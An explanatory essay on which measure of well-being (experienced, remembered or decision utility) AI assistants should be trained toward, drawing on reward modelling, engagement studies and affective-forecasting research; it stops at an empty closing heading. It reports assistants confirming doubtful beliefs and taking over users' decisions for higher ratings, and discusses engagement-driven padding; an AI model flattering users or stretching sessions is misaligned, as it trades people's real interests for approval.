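# Experienced, remembered and decision utility as targets for AI assistants

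## What it can mean for an assistant to do a person good

Experienced, remembered and decision utility are three measures of how good an outcome is for a person. Experienced utility is how the outcome feels while it lasts, remembered utility is how the person judges it afterwards, and decision utility is how much it weighs when the person chooses. Behavioural economists separated these measures because they often differ. The differences matter for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude because developers shape an assistant's behaviour with signals from people, including ratings, surveys and records of who comes back, and each signal reflects a different mixture of the measures. Anyone who trains an assistant to be good for its users therefore has to decide which measure to aim at. Two rival answers use none of these measures and aim instead at how the person's work and life turn out, or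 at what the person would approve of after informed and unhurried thought.

An invented case shows how widely judgments of the same help can differ. Late one night, a woman who has quarrelled with her manager pastes an angry resignation letter into an assistant and asks it to polish the wording. The assistant returns a cold, fluent version with the two worst accusations moved to the top. She is delighted and clicks the thumbs-up. Ten minutes later she sends the letter, and for an hour she feels better than she has in months. Some weeks later, she may remember that night as the time she finally stood up for herself, or she may prefer not to talk about it. After a year, she may have a better job, or she may have spent seven months unemployed and be unable to ask her old manager for a reference.

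The assistant did well judged by her thumbs-up and by how she felt in the hour after sending, though a record of her mood through to the morning might include some dread at four o'clock. She might remember the evening fondly or with regret, and her memory need not match the state of her career, since people are sometimes proud of evenings that did them considerable harm. A more cautious assistant may not have served her better. A suggestion to sleep on it would have annoyed her at the time and might have saved the reference, but it might also have kept her for another year in a job she was right to leave.

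Something close to this does happen. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. In one cluster of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, mostly to romantic interests, relatives and former partners, and had often regretted it immediately ("it wasn't me", as the cluster's summary puts it). In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, thumbs-up ratings were more common than average when users were handing personal decisions or moral judgments over to Claude, or when Claude was confirming doubtful beliefs. They were much less common than average when users had already acted on the advice and showed signs of having acted against their own values. The method partly produces that drop, because the classifier relied on expressions of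 regret to find those cases and could only catch regret voiced in the same conversation. Even so, the pattern fits the resignation letter example, where approval is high before the consequences arrive.

### The kinds of utility

Most of the vocabulary for these differences comes from *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997).

Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Researchers infer it from what a person picks or would pay. In the letter example, the evidence is that the woman preferred the sharper draft, sent it, and returned to the same assistant with her next problem.

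Instant utility is how good or bad a person feels at one moment. Researchers get at it by asking on the spot, or from bodily signs such as small changes in facial expression. Experienced utility is the quality of feeling during a whole episode, and its total adds up instant utility over time, so that an hour of relief counts for more than a minute of it. (Kahneman and colleagues work out formally when such adding is legitimate.)

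Remembered utility is a person's overall judgment of a past episode, made from memory. Kahneman and colleagues treat it as a second way of measuring experienced utility, but a biased one, because people tend to remember an episode by its most intense moment and its last moment (the peak-end rule). Keeping memory and experience apart is clearer, because a good ending can improve the memory of a wretched evening without making the evening itself less wretched. Predicted utility is how good or bad a person expects an outcome to feel. When the woman pressed send, she expected to wake up free, and she may have been right or wrong.

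The 1997 paper also gives an example in which a person's choices don't reflect his experience. A patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand in pain, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is equally likely to use either toaster. The two toasters therefore have the same decision utility for him, although the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility. An observer who recorded only his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good for him.

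The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" in 1789 to mean pleasure and pain. Twentieth-century economists defined it by choice alone. They argued that private feelings can't be measured, and that choices already carry all the information because a rational person who wants pleasant feelings will choose whatever brings them. Kahneman and colleagues dispute both arguments. They point out that reports of pain rise with the strength of a shock in an orderly way that is similar from person to person, much as reports of loudness rise with the intensity of a sound, and loudness is accepted as measurable. They also found that people with normal memories chose to repeat the more painful of two experiences because they remembered it as the milder one. The amnesic patient is an extreme case of the same problem.

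### Three theories of well-being

None of this settles which kind of utility matters. Kahneman and colleagues apply their analysis of feeling where a separate value judgment has already identified feeling as a relevant standard, and they do not claim that it always is one. That judgment belongs to philosophy, where well-being means what is ultimately good for a person. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) contrasts well-being with instrumental goods such as wealth, which are worth having only for what they lead to. A job is at least partly an instrumental good, so without a view about what the woman's career is for, even the state of that career a year on cannot settle whether she is better off.

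Philosophers usually sort the possible views into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, the simplest version holds that the value of an experience depends on its duration and intensity, which is very nearly a description of total experienced utility. A hedonist would want the woman's mood recorded through the night and the following months. Her memory of the evening would matter to a hedonist only as a rough estimate of how the evening felt and as a source of new feelings each time she recalls it.

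Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Shaw's 1999 judgement that this was probably the dominant view of welfare among economists and philosophers. Choices are the usual evidence of wants, so the theory is linked to decision utility, but only loosely. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* gives Parfit's version of the theory, in which what is best for someone is what would best fulfil his desires "throughout his life", whereas a choice made at midnight reflects only the desires of that night. The woman wanted to wound her manager, but she also wanted a reference. Many desire theorists would add that only informed desires count, or only the desires a person wishes to have. That addition moves the theory away from decision utility and towards reflective endorsement, the approval a person gives after informed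 and unhurried thought.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship and accomplishment, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. No kind of utility corresponds to this view. Its natural measure is whether the woman's life has such things in it, such as decent work and old colleagues who still speak to her.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) lists the same three families, with theories of virtue as a fourth, and argues that AI systems meant to support human flourishing should work with all of them rather than choose one, since good character helps people reach worthwhile goals and reaching goals tends to bring satisfaction and happiness. This is an attractive account of a good life, but it is less helpful with the resignation letter, where the theories support different replies and the assistant has to produce one. Whoever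 trains the assistant ends up ranking the replies, and the ranking implies a view about well-being even if nobody has stated it.

### How feedback trains an assistant

Developers usually begin with a language model trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. They have it produce two or more answers to the same request, and raters rank the answers by preference. The developers then use many thousands of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters will prefer. It gives each answer a single number.

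Turning preferences into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one, which Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace back to the economics of choice, is that people mostly pick the option with the higher utility and sometimes slip. For two answers A and B it comes to this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

Here U is the utility of each answer and β sets how reliably people choose the better one. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they choose the better answer nearly every time. With β fixed at 1, people choose A in 73 per cent of comparisons if its utility is one point higher, and in 88 per cent if it is two points higher. Training the reward model uses the formula in reverse, to estimate utilities from people's choices. If 73 raters in 100 prefer the cold, fluent letter to a milder one,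 the model learns to score it about one point higher.

The formula estimates decision utility on the strong assumption that every departure from a person's true preference is random noise, which averages out over enough comparisons. Tan and colleagues object that real departures are systematic. For example, anger at midnight pushes people towards the harsher draft each time, so collecting more comparisons from angry people increases confidence in the estimate without correcting the bias.

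The next step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Over many rounds, the assistant comes to write the kind of answers the raters preferred. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now also generate training data from written principles, though human feedback remains central. Unlike a rater's click, a written principle can explicitly refer to effects a year later. But a model that uses the principle to grade a draft letter still does so when the letter is drafted, so it has to predict those effects.

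After release, the developer runs live tests, giving different versions of the assistant to different groups of users. It then compares the groups on figures such as the length of conversations, the share of people who return, or answers to a survey question about recommending the product to a friend. A version that does better has a good chance of being released to everyone. These figures measure engagement, meaning how often and how much people use a product, so they too belong mainly with decision utility, this time measured in everyday use.

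A rater comparing two drafts of the letter is often not the person who will send it and live with the result. Even the woman herself, when she clicks, has read the draft but has not yet experienced sending it. Her click is a well-informed judgment of the prose, but it is only a forecast of what the letter will do for her, which makes it closer to predicted utility. The problem is older than chatbots. Hui (2012), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, observed that most methods for learning what software users want ask them to imagine a design and say how useful it would be, and proposed letting them try the design first. That is possible with a menu layout, which people can try in a few minutes, but not with a resignation.

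### Target and proxy

The target is the good that developers want training to produce, and the proxy is the signal they optimise. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that for personal advice the proxy is now far from any worthwhile target. Developers optimise approval at the end of a reply, while the outcomes that matter, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal, appear days or months later. The paper gives the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer and may well be true. Repeated every few days for two months, it can delay a reckoning the user needs, and ratings of single replies will not capture that harm.

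The drift has a technical cause as well as a commercial one. Reinforcement learning works best when a score follows each action closely. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds, and a large service collects many of them. The woman's report on her situation a year later arrives only once, if she agrees to give it. By then her situation also depends on the job market and many other decisions, so hardly any of it can be attributed to one exchange with an assistant. Engineers call this the credit-assignment problem. Training drifts towards whichever signal is plentiful, even when everyone involved thinks a scarcer one matters more.

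The measured effect is smaller than this argument suggests. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model of the kind used to train Claude on 360 artificial prompts, chosen because they tended to draw out replies that take over a user's judgment. For each prompt they sampled 32 replies and took the one the reward model scored highest. Selecting harder for a high score neither raised nor lowered the share of such replies much, though the raw thumbs data might have suggested a rise. Results could differ for models trained more directly on users' ratings. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

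For many requests the gap hardly matters. A script that runs correctly tonight will usually still look like a good answer next month, so choice, memory and outcome agree. Anderson and colleagues accept that immediate preference is a reasonable thing to optimise in coding or summarising. They want a different objective only for help with people's lives, and only as a mode that users can opt into.

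Complaints about training on approval often confuse two different mistakes. A developer who wants users' lives to go well, and who optimises the thumbs-up because it is easy to collect, may have a bad proxy. Follow-up studies could reveal this, and a better measurement could fix it. Another developer may optimise the thumbs-up because they believe that what is good for customers is what they choose. For that developer, the thumbs-up is very close to the target itself, and a survey showing that users later felt worse would not prove that the training had failed by its own standard. The dispute is then about well-being, specifically how much people's choices can reveal about what is good for them.

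## Decision utility: what choices and return visits reveal

A developer who equates what is good for customers with what they choose relies on what economists call revealed preference. If a person picks option x when y was also available, her choice reveals that she prefers x to y. Her choices are consistent if she never picks y when x was available. Someone who chooses consistently across every pair and trio of options behaves as if she had ranked them all from best to worst. An economist can assign numbers to that ranking and call them utilities.

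So far this ranking only describes her behaviour. To use it as a guide to her good, the developer has to assume that whatever she ranks higher is better for her. That assumption is safe only if her preferences are stable over time, she knows what the options are and what will follow from them, and she has no self-control problems, meaning that she picks in the moment what she would have picked in advance. The woman with the resignation letter arguably met none of these conditions. She was angry that night, she could not know whether she would find another job, and at lunchtime she might well have made a rule against writing to her manager after midnight.

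Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that online platforms make the same assumption whenever they infer what users want from what users do. An assistant's developer has several records of what users do, and some are better evidence of what they want than others. A return visit shows that the person chose the assistant over whatever else they might have done just then, which may mean little if they were alone at two in the morning. It may also reflect a drive to seek the product without any pleasure in using it. Session length is even harder to interpret, because an assistant that gets a spreadsheet formula wrong four times will have longer sessions than one that gets it right. Meta has nonetheless trained a social chatbot on engagement. Subscribing takes more thought, since the person pays money and considers a month rather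 than a minute, although an automatic renewal may involve no decision at all. Economists use surveys to collect a fourth measure, the payment a person would demand to give the product up.

### Present bias

People often plan one thing and do another when the moment comes. The usual description of this is the beta-delta model, which economists associate with a 1997 paper by David Laibson. Let u₀ be how good an option is for the person now, and u₁, u₂ and so on how good its effects are in later periods. She chooses as though the option were worth

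u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here δ is ordinary impatience. It reduces the weight of a consequence by the same proportion for each period of delay, and on its own it never makes anyone reverse a plan. When β is below 1, the person has present bias, and every later consequence, even one that arrives tomorrow, gets an extra discount that is absent at β = 1.

Suppose a trainee has a report due tonight and an assistant that could write it. "Write it for me" is worth +4 to her now, as a free evening, and −6 later, when she has to produce a report unaided in front of a client. She multiplies all future utility by β = 0.6, with no other discounting. Tonight the option is worth 4 − (0.6 × 6) = +0.4, so she picks it. A week earlier, both the free evening and the client meeting were in the future, so β would have applied to both. The option would have been worth 0.6 × (4 − 6) = −1.2, and she would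 have rejected it.

The developer's logs contain only tonight's request. With these payoffs, the reversal happens for any β below two-thirds, so it doesn't require an unusually weak will. If the trainee foresees the reversal, she should be willing, a week ahead, to accept a loss of up to 1.2 to have the option switched off. If she wrongly expects to resist, she will see no reason to accept any loss. Experimenters can therefore look for present bias by offering people a way to restrict their own later choices and seeing who takes it, though they will miss people who don't foresee the reversal.

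In a well-known demonstration from *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people make real choices between "highbrow" and "lowbrow" films. Some chose one film at a time, to watch soon. Others chose the whole set at once, so they would watch some of the films only after a delay. This second group picked more highbrow films. A similar experiment, with a choice between instant-win lottery tickets and tickets for a later prize draw, also matched the researchers' predictions.

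The result is less clear than it looks because people who choose several things together also tend to mix them, as Read and colleagues predicted and found. Some of the extra highbrow films may therefore reflect a taste for variety. A better test would offer a single film and vary only the delay. A blog post, *four weddings and discount rate* (2009), describes a talk about such a test. About 60 per cent chose the lowbrow film for the same night and roughly the reverse happened with a week's notice, but those figures are one listener's recollection. It is also unclear whether anyone made a mistake. In a letter published in Farrell's *More on Netflix* (2004), a reader named Hunt Stilwell pointed out that watching *Armageddon* instead of *Schindler's List* has hardly any later downside beyond some wasted time. The trainee's case is different because her choice has a real consequence on a particular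 day.

### When more use means less benefit

Kleinberg and colleagues build this kind of conflict into a model of a platform that shows people one item after another, such as posts or videos. The company in the model wants only to benefit its users, but it can observe only how long they stay.

Each user has two selves. The deliberate self decides whether to visit, and has a limited appetite for what is on offer. The impulsive self reacts to the item in front of it. If the item appeals, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The model has four quantities:

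- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate self.
- W is what the time would be worth if the user spent it elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls moreishness, as with crisps.

The expected number of items in a session, T, and the expected benefit to the deliberate self, S, are then

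T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session that the deliberate self wanted. The second term covers the items the user consumes afterwards, each of which brings the deliberate self no benefit and a loss of W. If S would be negative, the deliberate self doesn't start the session.

As an invented example, suppose that v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that the deliberate self wants five items on average, and that the company changes only moreishness.

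| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit to the deliberate self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 (about 0.83) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As moreishness rises, sessions double in length while the user's benefit falls to zero. If it rises one step further, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness varies, sessions are longest at the level where the user is no better off than if the platform did not exist.

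Improving the content can produce the same rise in use. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, sessions again go from five items to ten, but now the benefit also doubles, from 5 to 10. A company that measures only session length cannot tell these two cases apart, however many users it tests.

Engagement tracks benefit when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has roughly equal value. The second condition matters even for people with perfect self-control, because a company can lengthen sessions by spreading the value more thinly. With v = 1.2, q = 0.9 and p = 0, a session lasts ten items and yields a benefit of 2, compared with 5 for the shorter session in the first row of the table. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With an assistant that people use at work, this failure may be more likely than compulsive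 use. The assistant might give six replies, each ending with an offer to continue, where one would do.

The model fits feeds better than conversations. A feed delivers the next item automatically, but a person has to type something to an assistant, and that pause gives the deliberate self a chance to intervene. In an extension of the model, Kleinberg and colleagues let users choose the next item from a menu. Having to choose interrupts the impulse, but previews can trigger it again, and each extra option makes it more likely that one will. The follow-up questions that some assistants suggest under a reply work much like these previews.

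The company can learn something from how many people visit that it can't learn from how long they stay, because the deliberate self decides whether to come at all. If sessions get longer while fewer people come, the product has probably become more moreish. Return visits are therefore better evidence than minutes. But someone whose assistant is built into a word processor never decides to visit it, and the model leaves out habit, which can bring people back whether or not the last visit helped them.

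### Paying people to use less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured habit and self-control in a 2020 experiment. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Everyone installed an app that recorded time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then assigned two treatments independently and at random.

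One treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Part of ordinary use therefore comes from earlier use, so a developer who counts return visits is partly counting the effects of previous visits.

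The other treatment let people set their own daily limits, which took effect the next day and which most people could not instantly override. Although nobody paid them to, 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. Use across the group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. (*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary of the experiment, puts the share at 89 per cent.) On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. From these results, the researchers estimate that self-control problems, amplified by habit, account for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day.

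The limits are important because they are choices too, so the researchers did not have to decide for anyone that two hours of Instagram is too much. A person who set a limit on Monday may still have chosen to scroll on Tuesday night. Her behaviour then gives two conflicting rankings of scrolling and stopping, and the developer has to decide which one to learn from.

Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day to phone use for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent had no wish to change how much they used their phones. The participants had also volunteered for the study, and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched their stated ideal, so a limit button deep in a settings menu would have less effect. A developer could still use the experiment's distinction between addictive and engaging features. Allcott and colleagues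 call a feature addictive if users choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, and engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. Both kinds raise use, so the developer has to ask people beforehand to tell them apart.

### The price of going without

A product that people overuse can still benefit them overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year in total. They compare this with estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to Americans, beyond what they pay. Economists can calculate such figures by asking people how much money they would want to give up a platform.

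People ask for a good deal of money to give up social media, but report feeling slightly better without it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for four weeks, and their self-reported overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. In the separate 2020 experiment, paying people to cut their use produced a gain of the same size, mostly through better concentration, without a clear change in happiness or anxiety. Allcott and colleagues estimate that a gain of this size is between a quarter and two-fifths of what psychological treatments such as self-help therapy achieve.

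One explanation is that people set the wrong price because they misjudge how they will feel. Another is that the price is right but the survey measures too little, since someone may want to follow the news or a cousin's wedding without expecting it to cheer her up. A third is that people are paying to avoid being left out. Someone may wish that a platform did not exist and still want to be on it as long as her friends are. This last explanation should apply less to assistants, because a person can use one without her friends.

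Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimate the corresponding prices for assistants in *What is Generative AI Worth?*. They asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools "for one month starting tomorrow morning" for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who accepted each amount to estimate an average price, which was $124.50 in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025. The median was far lower, at $11.48, up from $3.39. Across about 115 million users, the average comes to $172 billion a year. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in the newest survey, from July 2026. The total rose after March because the number of users grew, while the value per user fell slightly.

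The gap between the average and the median shows that a minority of users accounts for much of the total. Half of users would go a month without any AI for less than $12, while 12 per cent refused even $500. After the researchers allowed for other differences, the median price was $36.90 higher for regular users than for infrequent users, but only $2.90 higher for paid subscribers than for non-subscribers. Frequency of use therefore tracks the asking price much better than payment does. This gives some support to developers who count return visits, but frequency and price both measure decision utility, so their agreement cannot show that either tracks how people's lives go.

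The survey has other limits. Its offers were hypothetical, so nobody had to live without the tools. The smallest offer was a dollar, so the survey can't distinguish someone who would have been glad to lose access from someone who would have missed it slightly. The social media experiment suggests that some people would be glad to, since its participants would have paid to have their own use restricted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their figures don't fully measure welfare, and they list "digital addiction" among the effects they leave out. A high price could come from a programmer who has doubled her output or from someone who can no longer get through an evening without a chatbot.

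### The defence of choice

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that even addiction can be rational. In their theory, using something today increases the desire for it tomorrow, and the person takes this into account. She starts and continues because she values the whole course of use more than the alternatives, so her growing use is not a sign of error. This is plausible because some ordinary habits grow in the same way. A violinist plays more as she gets better, and someone who has learned how to brief an assistant gets more out of it and so uses it more. A developer who assumed that every habit indicates a problem would be wrong about both people.

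The theory also predicts that people who know a habit will soon become expensive will begin cutting down beforehand, because a weaker habit will make the expensive period easier. Allcott and colleagues told the people in the payment group about the payments three weeks before they began. In those three weeks, people cut their use by only 12 per cent of what the researchers' model predicts for someone who takes full account of the habit, and they may not have cut it at all. Yet they forecast quite accurately how much less they would use the apps once the payments had ended, so they understood the habit but mostly did not act on what they knew. This is strong evidence against rational addiction as an account of social media use. Using an assistant at work may be closer to playing the violin, and this experiment provides no evidence about that.

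Respect for autonomy is a separate defence, and it does not require people to choose wisely, because adults are entitled to run their own lives. A company that refuses a request for the user's own good claims, after a few messages, to know her interests better than she does, and it will sometimes be wrong. This is a good reason to polish the resignation letter when the woman asks, but a much weaker reason to train the assistant on the fact that she asked. Doing what she requests defers to her judgment, whereas adjusting a product until she makes more requests influences it. Autonomy also covers instructions people give in advance. If the trainee tells the assistant on Sunday not to write her reports and asks it on Thursday to write one, respect for her autonomy applies to both instructions.

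The economist Robert Sugden doubts that there is a right answer about which of them expresses what she really wants. He objects to a common picture in behavioural economics, in which each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences who is let down by faulty psychology. Psychologists have shown that choices shift with delay, mood and presentation, but they have not found an inner agent whose preferences stay fixed. Read and colleagues ended their film paper by asking whether choosing in advance or on the spot comes closer to what people "really" want. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's preferences as the real ones, but they adopt this perspective without deriving it from evidence. The estimate that 31 per cent of social media use comes from self-control problems depends on a similar decision. In the trainee's case, −1.2 is her valuation from one date and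 +0.4 her valuation from another, and the arithmetic gives no reason to treat the earlier one as more truly hers.

Sugden's doubt should make developers wary of claiming to know users' true preferences. But it does not support engagement as a target, because if there is no consistent preference to recover, a longer session does not reveal one. Sugden concludes that economists should care about the opportunities people have, whatever they do with them. An assistant built on that view would offer people real options, including the option to restrict the assistant in advance. Such restrictions need not be absolute. In the 2020 experiment, some participants could override a limit only after waiting two, five or 20 minutes, which left the final decision with them but gave the urge time to pass.

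## Predicted utility: errors in forecasting one's own feelings

Even people without present bias can choose badly for themselves if they misjudge how the result will feel. The woman's thumbs-up for her resignation letter was partly a forecast of how she would feel. A user choosing between two replies to "should I tell my sister what I really think?" has to guess what the next family Christmas would be like after each, and someone who pays for a year of a companion chatbot is guessing what the evenings with it will be like. Decision utility therefore depends partly on predicted utility, and a reward model trained on people's choices learns their forecasting errors too.

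Psychologists who study affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own future feelings, have found several errors that most people make in the same direction.

### How forecasts go wrong

Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) divides a forecast of one's own feelings into four parts: whether the feeling will be pleasant, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. People predict very accurately whether a feeling will be pleasant. The best-known errors concern strength and duration, and psychologists call the tendency to overestimate them the impact bias.

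One cause is focalism, thinking about a single event and forgetting everything else that will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine how they will feel after a big win. The fans picture the game but leave out the work deadlines, car repairs and visiting friends that will also affect their mood that week.

People also mispredict their feelings because they overlook their own capacity to recover. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) compares this capacity to an immune system. After a rejection, for example, a job applicant may find reasons to believe that they never really wanted the job or that the interviewer was incompetent. Such explanations work best when people don't notice themselves producing them, so people don't expect the relief. Because this process eases bad feelings, overlooking it should make people overestimate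 how long misery lasts, but not how long joy lasts.

People also project their present mood forward. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin put this into a simple formula in 2003:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future mood + α × utility in the present mood

At α = 0 the forecast is correct, and at α = 1 the person assumes that she will always feel as she does now. Suppose that having sent her resignation letter is worth +8 to the woman while she is furious and −2 once she is calm. With α = 0.4, she predicts (0.6 × −2) + (0.4 × 8) = +2 for the following week, so she sends it. Any α above 0.2 gives her a forecast with the wrong sign. Projection bias differs from present bias, where she could predict next week's feelings correctly and still give them too little weight. Waiting until morning reduces the error from projection because her mood will then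 be closer to the one she will have the following week.

Finally, people may imagine the wrong event. Someone who has never been through a break-up may picture a worse one than she gets. This error seems especially likely with a new product, since someone who has never confided in a chatbot has little to base a forecast on.

### Break-ups, tenure and a failed job application

Gilbert and colleagues compared forecasts with experience in six studies. In the first, students rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. Those who had never been through a break-up predicted they would rate their happiness 3.89 two months after one. Students who had gone through one within the past two months reported 5.42, slightly above the 5.27 reported by those who had never had one. Forecasts for good news were much more accurate. Single students predicted 5.79 for six months into a relationship, and students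 in relationships reported 5.91 or 5.71, depending on how long the relationship had lasted.

Some of the students with recent break-ups had presumably ended the relationship themselves and were glad to be out of it. The researchers turned next to tenure decisions, because hardly anyone wants to be refused tenure, the permanent post that American universities grant or deny junior academics after some years. At the University of Texas at Austin, 33 assistant professors who had not yet come up for a decision predicted how happy they would be after each outcome, and 67 former assistant professors who had received a decision reported how happy they were.

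| Outcome and time since the decision | Average forecast | Average reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure granted, years 1 to 5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Tenure refused, years 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure granted, years 6 to 10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Tenure refused, years 6 to 10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

For the first five years, the assistant professors expected the tenure decision to make a difference of about two and a half points. The actual difference was about half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. But only seven people in the study had missed tenure in the previous five years, so the figures are compatible with a real difference of a point or more. The comparison also involves different people. Those who most dreaded a refusal may have worked hardest to avoid one, in which case the people refused tenure would tend to be those who minded less.

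A study of the 1994 election for governor of Texas avoided this problem by following the same voters. A month after the vote, the researchers reached 25 of the 57 people they had questioned at a polling station. Supporters of the losing candidate had expected their happiness to be 4.07, but it was 5.33. Their opinion of the winner, George Bush, had also risen from 2.93 to 3.60 on a seven-point scale, although they had predicted no change and he had not yet taken office. This seems to be an effect of the repair process.

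The last of the six studies tested that process more directly. Female students applied for a $25 job by answering questions into a microphone. Half of them believed that a single business student would decide, based on questions with little relevance to the job. The rest believed that three business students would reject them only if all three independently agreed. Everyone then received a rejection letter. An unfair decision is easier to explain away, but the applicants did not anticipate this. They predicted that ten minutes later their happiness would be down by 1.9 points on a ten-point scale after an unfair rejection and by 2 points after a fair one. The actual drops were zero and 1.26 points. The groups had only about 20 people each, and the broadest statistical test of the pattern fell short of significance, though the specific comparison after ten minutes was significant.

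In the break-up, tenure and election studies taken together, people clearly exaggerated the effects of bad events but hardly exaggerated those of good ones. Suppose a user is choosing between a reply that encourages her to apply for a job now and one that suggests waiting a year. If she expects a rejection to hurt for months, the second reply will look better to her than it should. An assistant trained on many such choices could become too cautious about setbacks that people get over. This is an inference, since none of the six studies involved advice, and it would not apply to setbacks with lasting practical consequences, such as losing a home.

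### How much comes from the question

In a typical forecasting study, researchers ask people to predict how happy they will feel in general if their candidate wins an election. After the election, they ask the same people how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the election. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue that most people take the first question to be about the election, so they predict their feelings about the election but later report their feelings in general.

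Suppose that thinking about a quarrel lowers someone's mood by four points, and that a month later she thinks about it for a tenth of her waking hours. The quarrel then lowers her average mood by 0.4 points. A forecast of a four-point drop would correctly describe how she will feel about the quarrel, but it would be ten times too high for how she will feel in general.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 394 students before and after the 2008 American presidential election. They randomly varied whether each question asked about feelings in general or about Barack Obama's victory. The wording barely affected the forecasts, which suggests that students read both versions the same way. In another group of students, at least three-quarters said they had taken the general forecasting question to be about the election. The later reports, however, depended heavily on the wording. Supporters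 of John McCain, who lost, had overestimated their unhappiness by 1.44 standard deviations when the later question was general, but by almost nothing when it mentioned Obama's victory.

In another study, students predicted their feelings after an exam. Some first predicted how they would feel about the grade itself, which made it clear that the next question was about their overall mood. Among students who got a lower grade than they expected, answering the grade question first reduced the average error from 1.94 points to 0.63 on a nine-point scale.

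These results are about averages. Students' forecasts of how they would feel about their grade were right on average, but the correlation between each student's forecast and later feeling was only 0.31. The correlation in the election study was 0.89, though much of that probably reflects the obvious difference between the winning and losing sides. An assistant that advises one person needs forecasts that are right for that person, which accurate averages don't guarantee.

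Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies. The overestimate averaged 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked about general feelings after a delay, and was much smaller when they asked straight after the event or mentioned the event in the question. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis omitted many contrary studies, misclassified others, miscoded some and pooled conditions designed to produce opposite effects. The biggest dispute was over studies that asked about the event immediately after it happened, for which the original analysis put the overestimate at about zero and Wilson and Gilbert's corrections raised it to 0.50. Levine, Lench and colleagues rejected the corrections in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) and pointed out that, even with them, the error was largest for general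 questions after a delay.

They also ran a new experiment with a newspaper article about a child's death. People who had read only a summary expected their bad feelings after the full article to reach 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Those who read it and answered at once rated their feelings 4.33, which was not reliably different from the forecast. After two minutes of a neutral video, the rating was 2.93. So people predicted the immediate feeling fairly well but not how quickly it would fade. The job study fits this pattern less well, because its applicants felt much better than they had predicted even just after reading the rejection letter.

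Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood later on, although confusing questions have exaggerated the error. They still disagree about whether people also overestimate how strongly they will feel while thinking about the event. Levine and colleagues think predicting these feelings accurately is valuable because many good decisions depend on them. A bereaved parent, for example, may feel much as before on most days and still be right to do a great deal to prevent another death. How quickly the feeling fades matters more for a smaller choice, such as whether to have an awkward conversation with a friend. The user may correctly predict how uncomfortable the conversation will be and still put it off because she imagines the discomfort lasting all month.

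### Forecasts about chatbots

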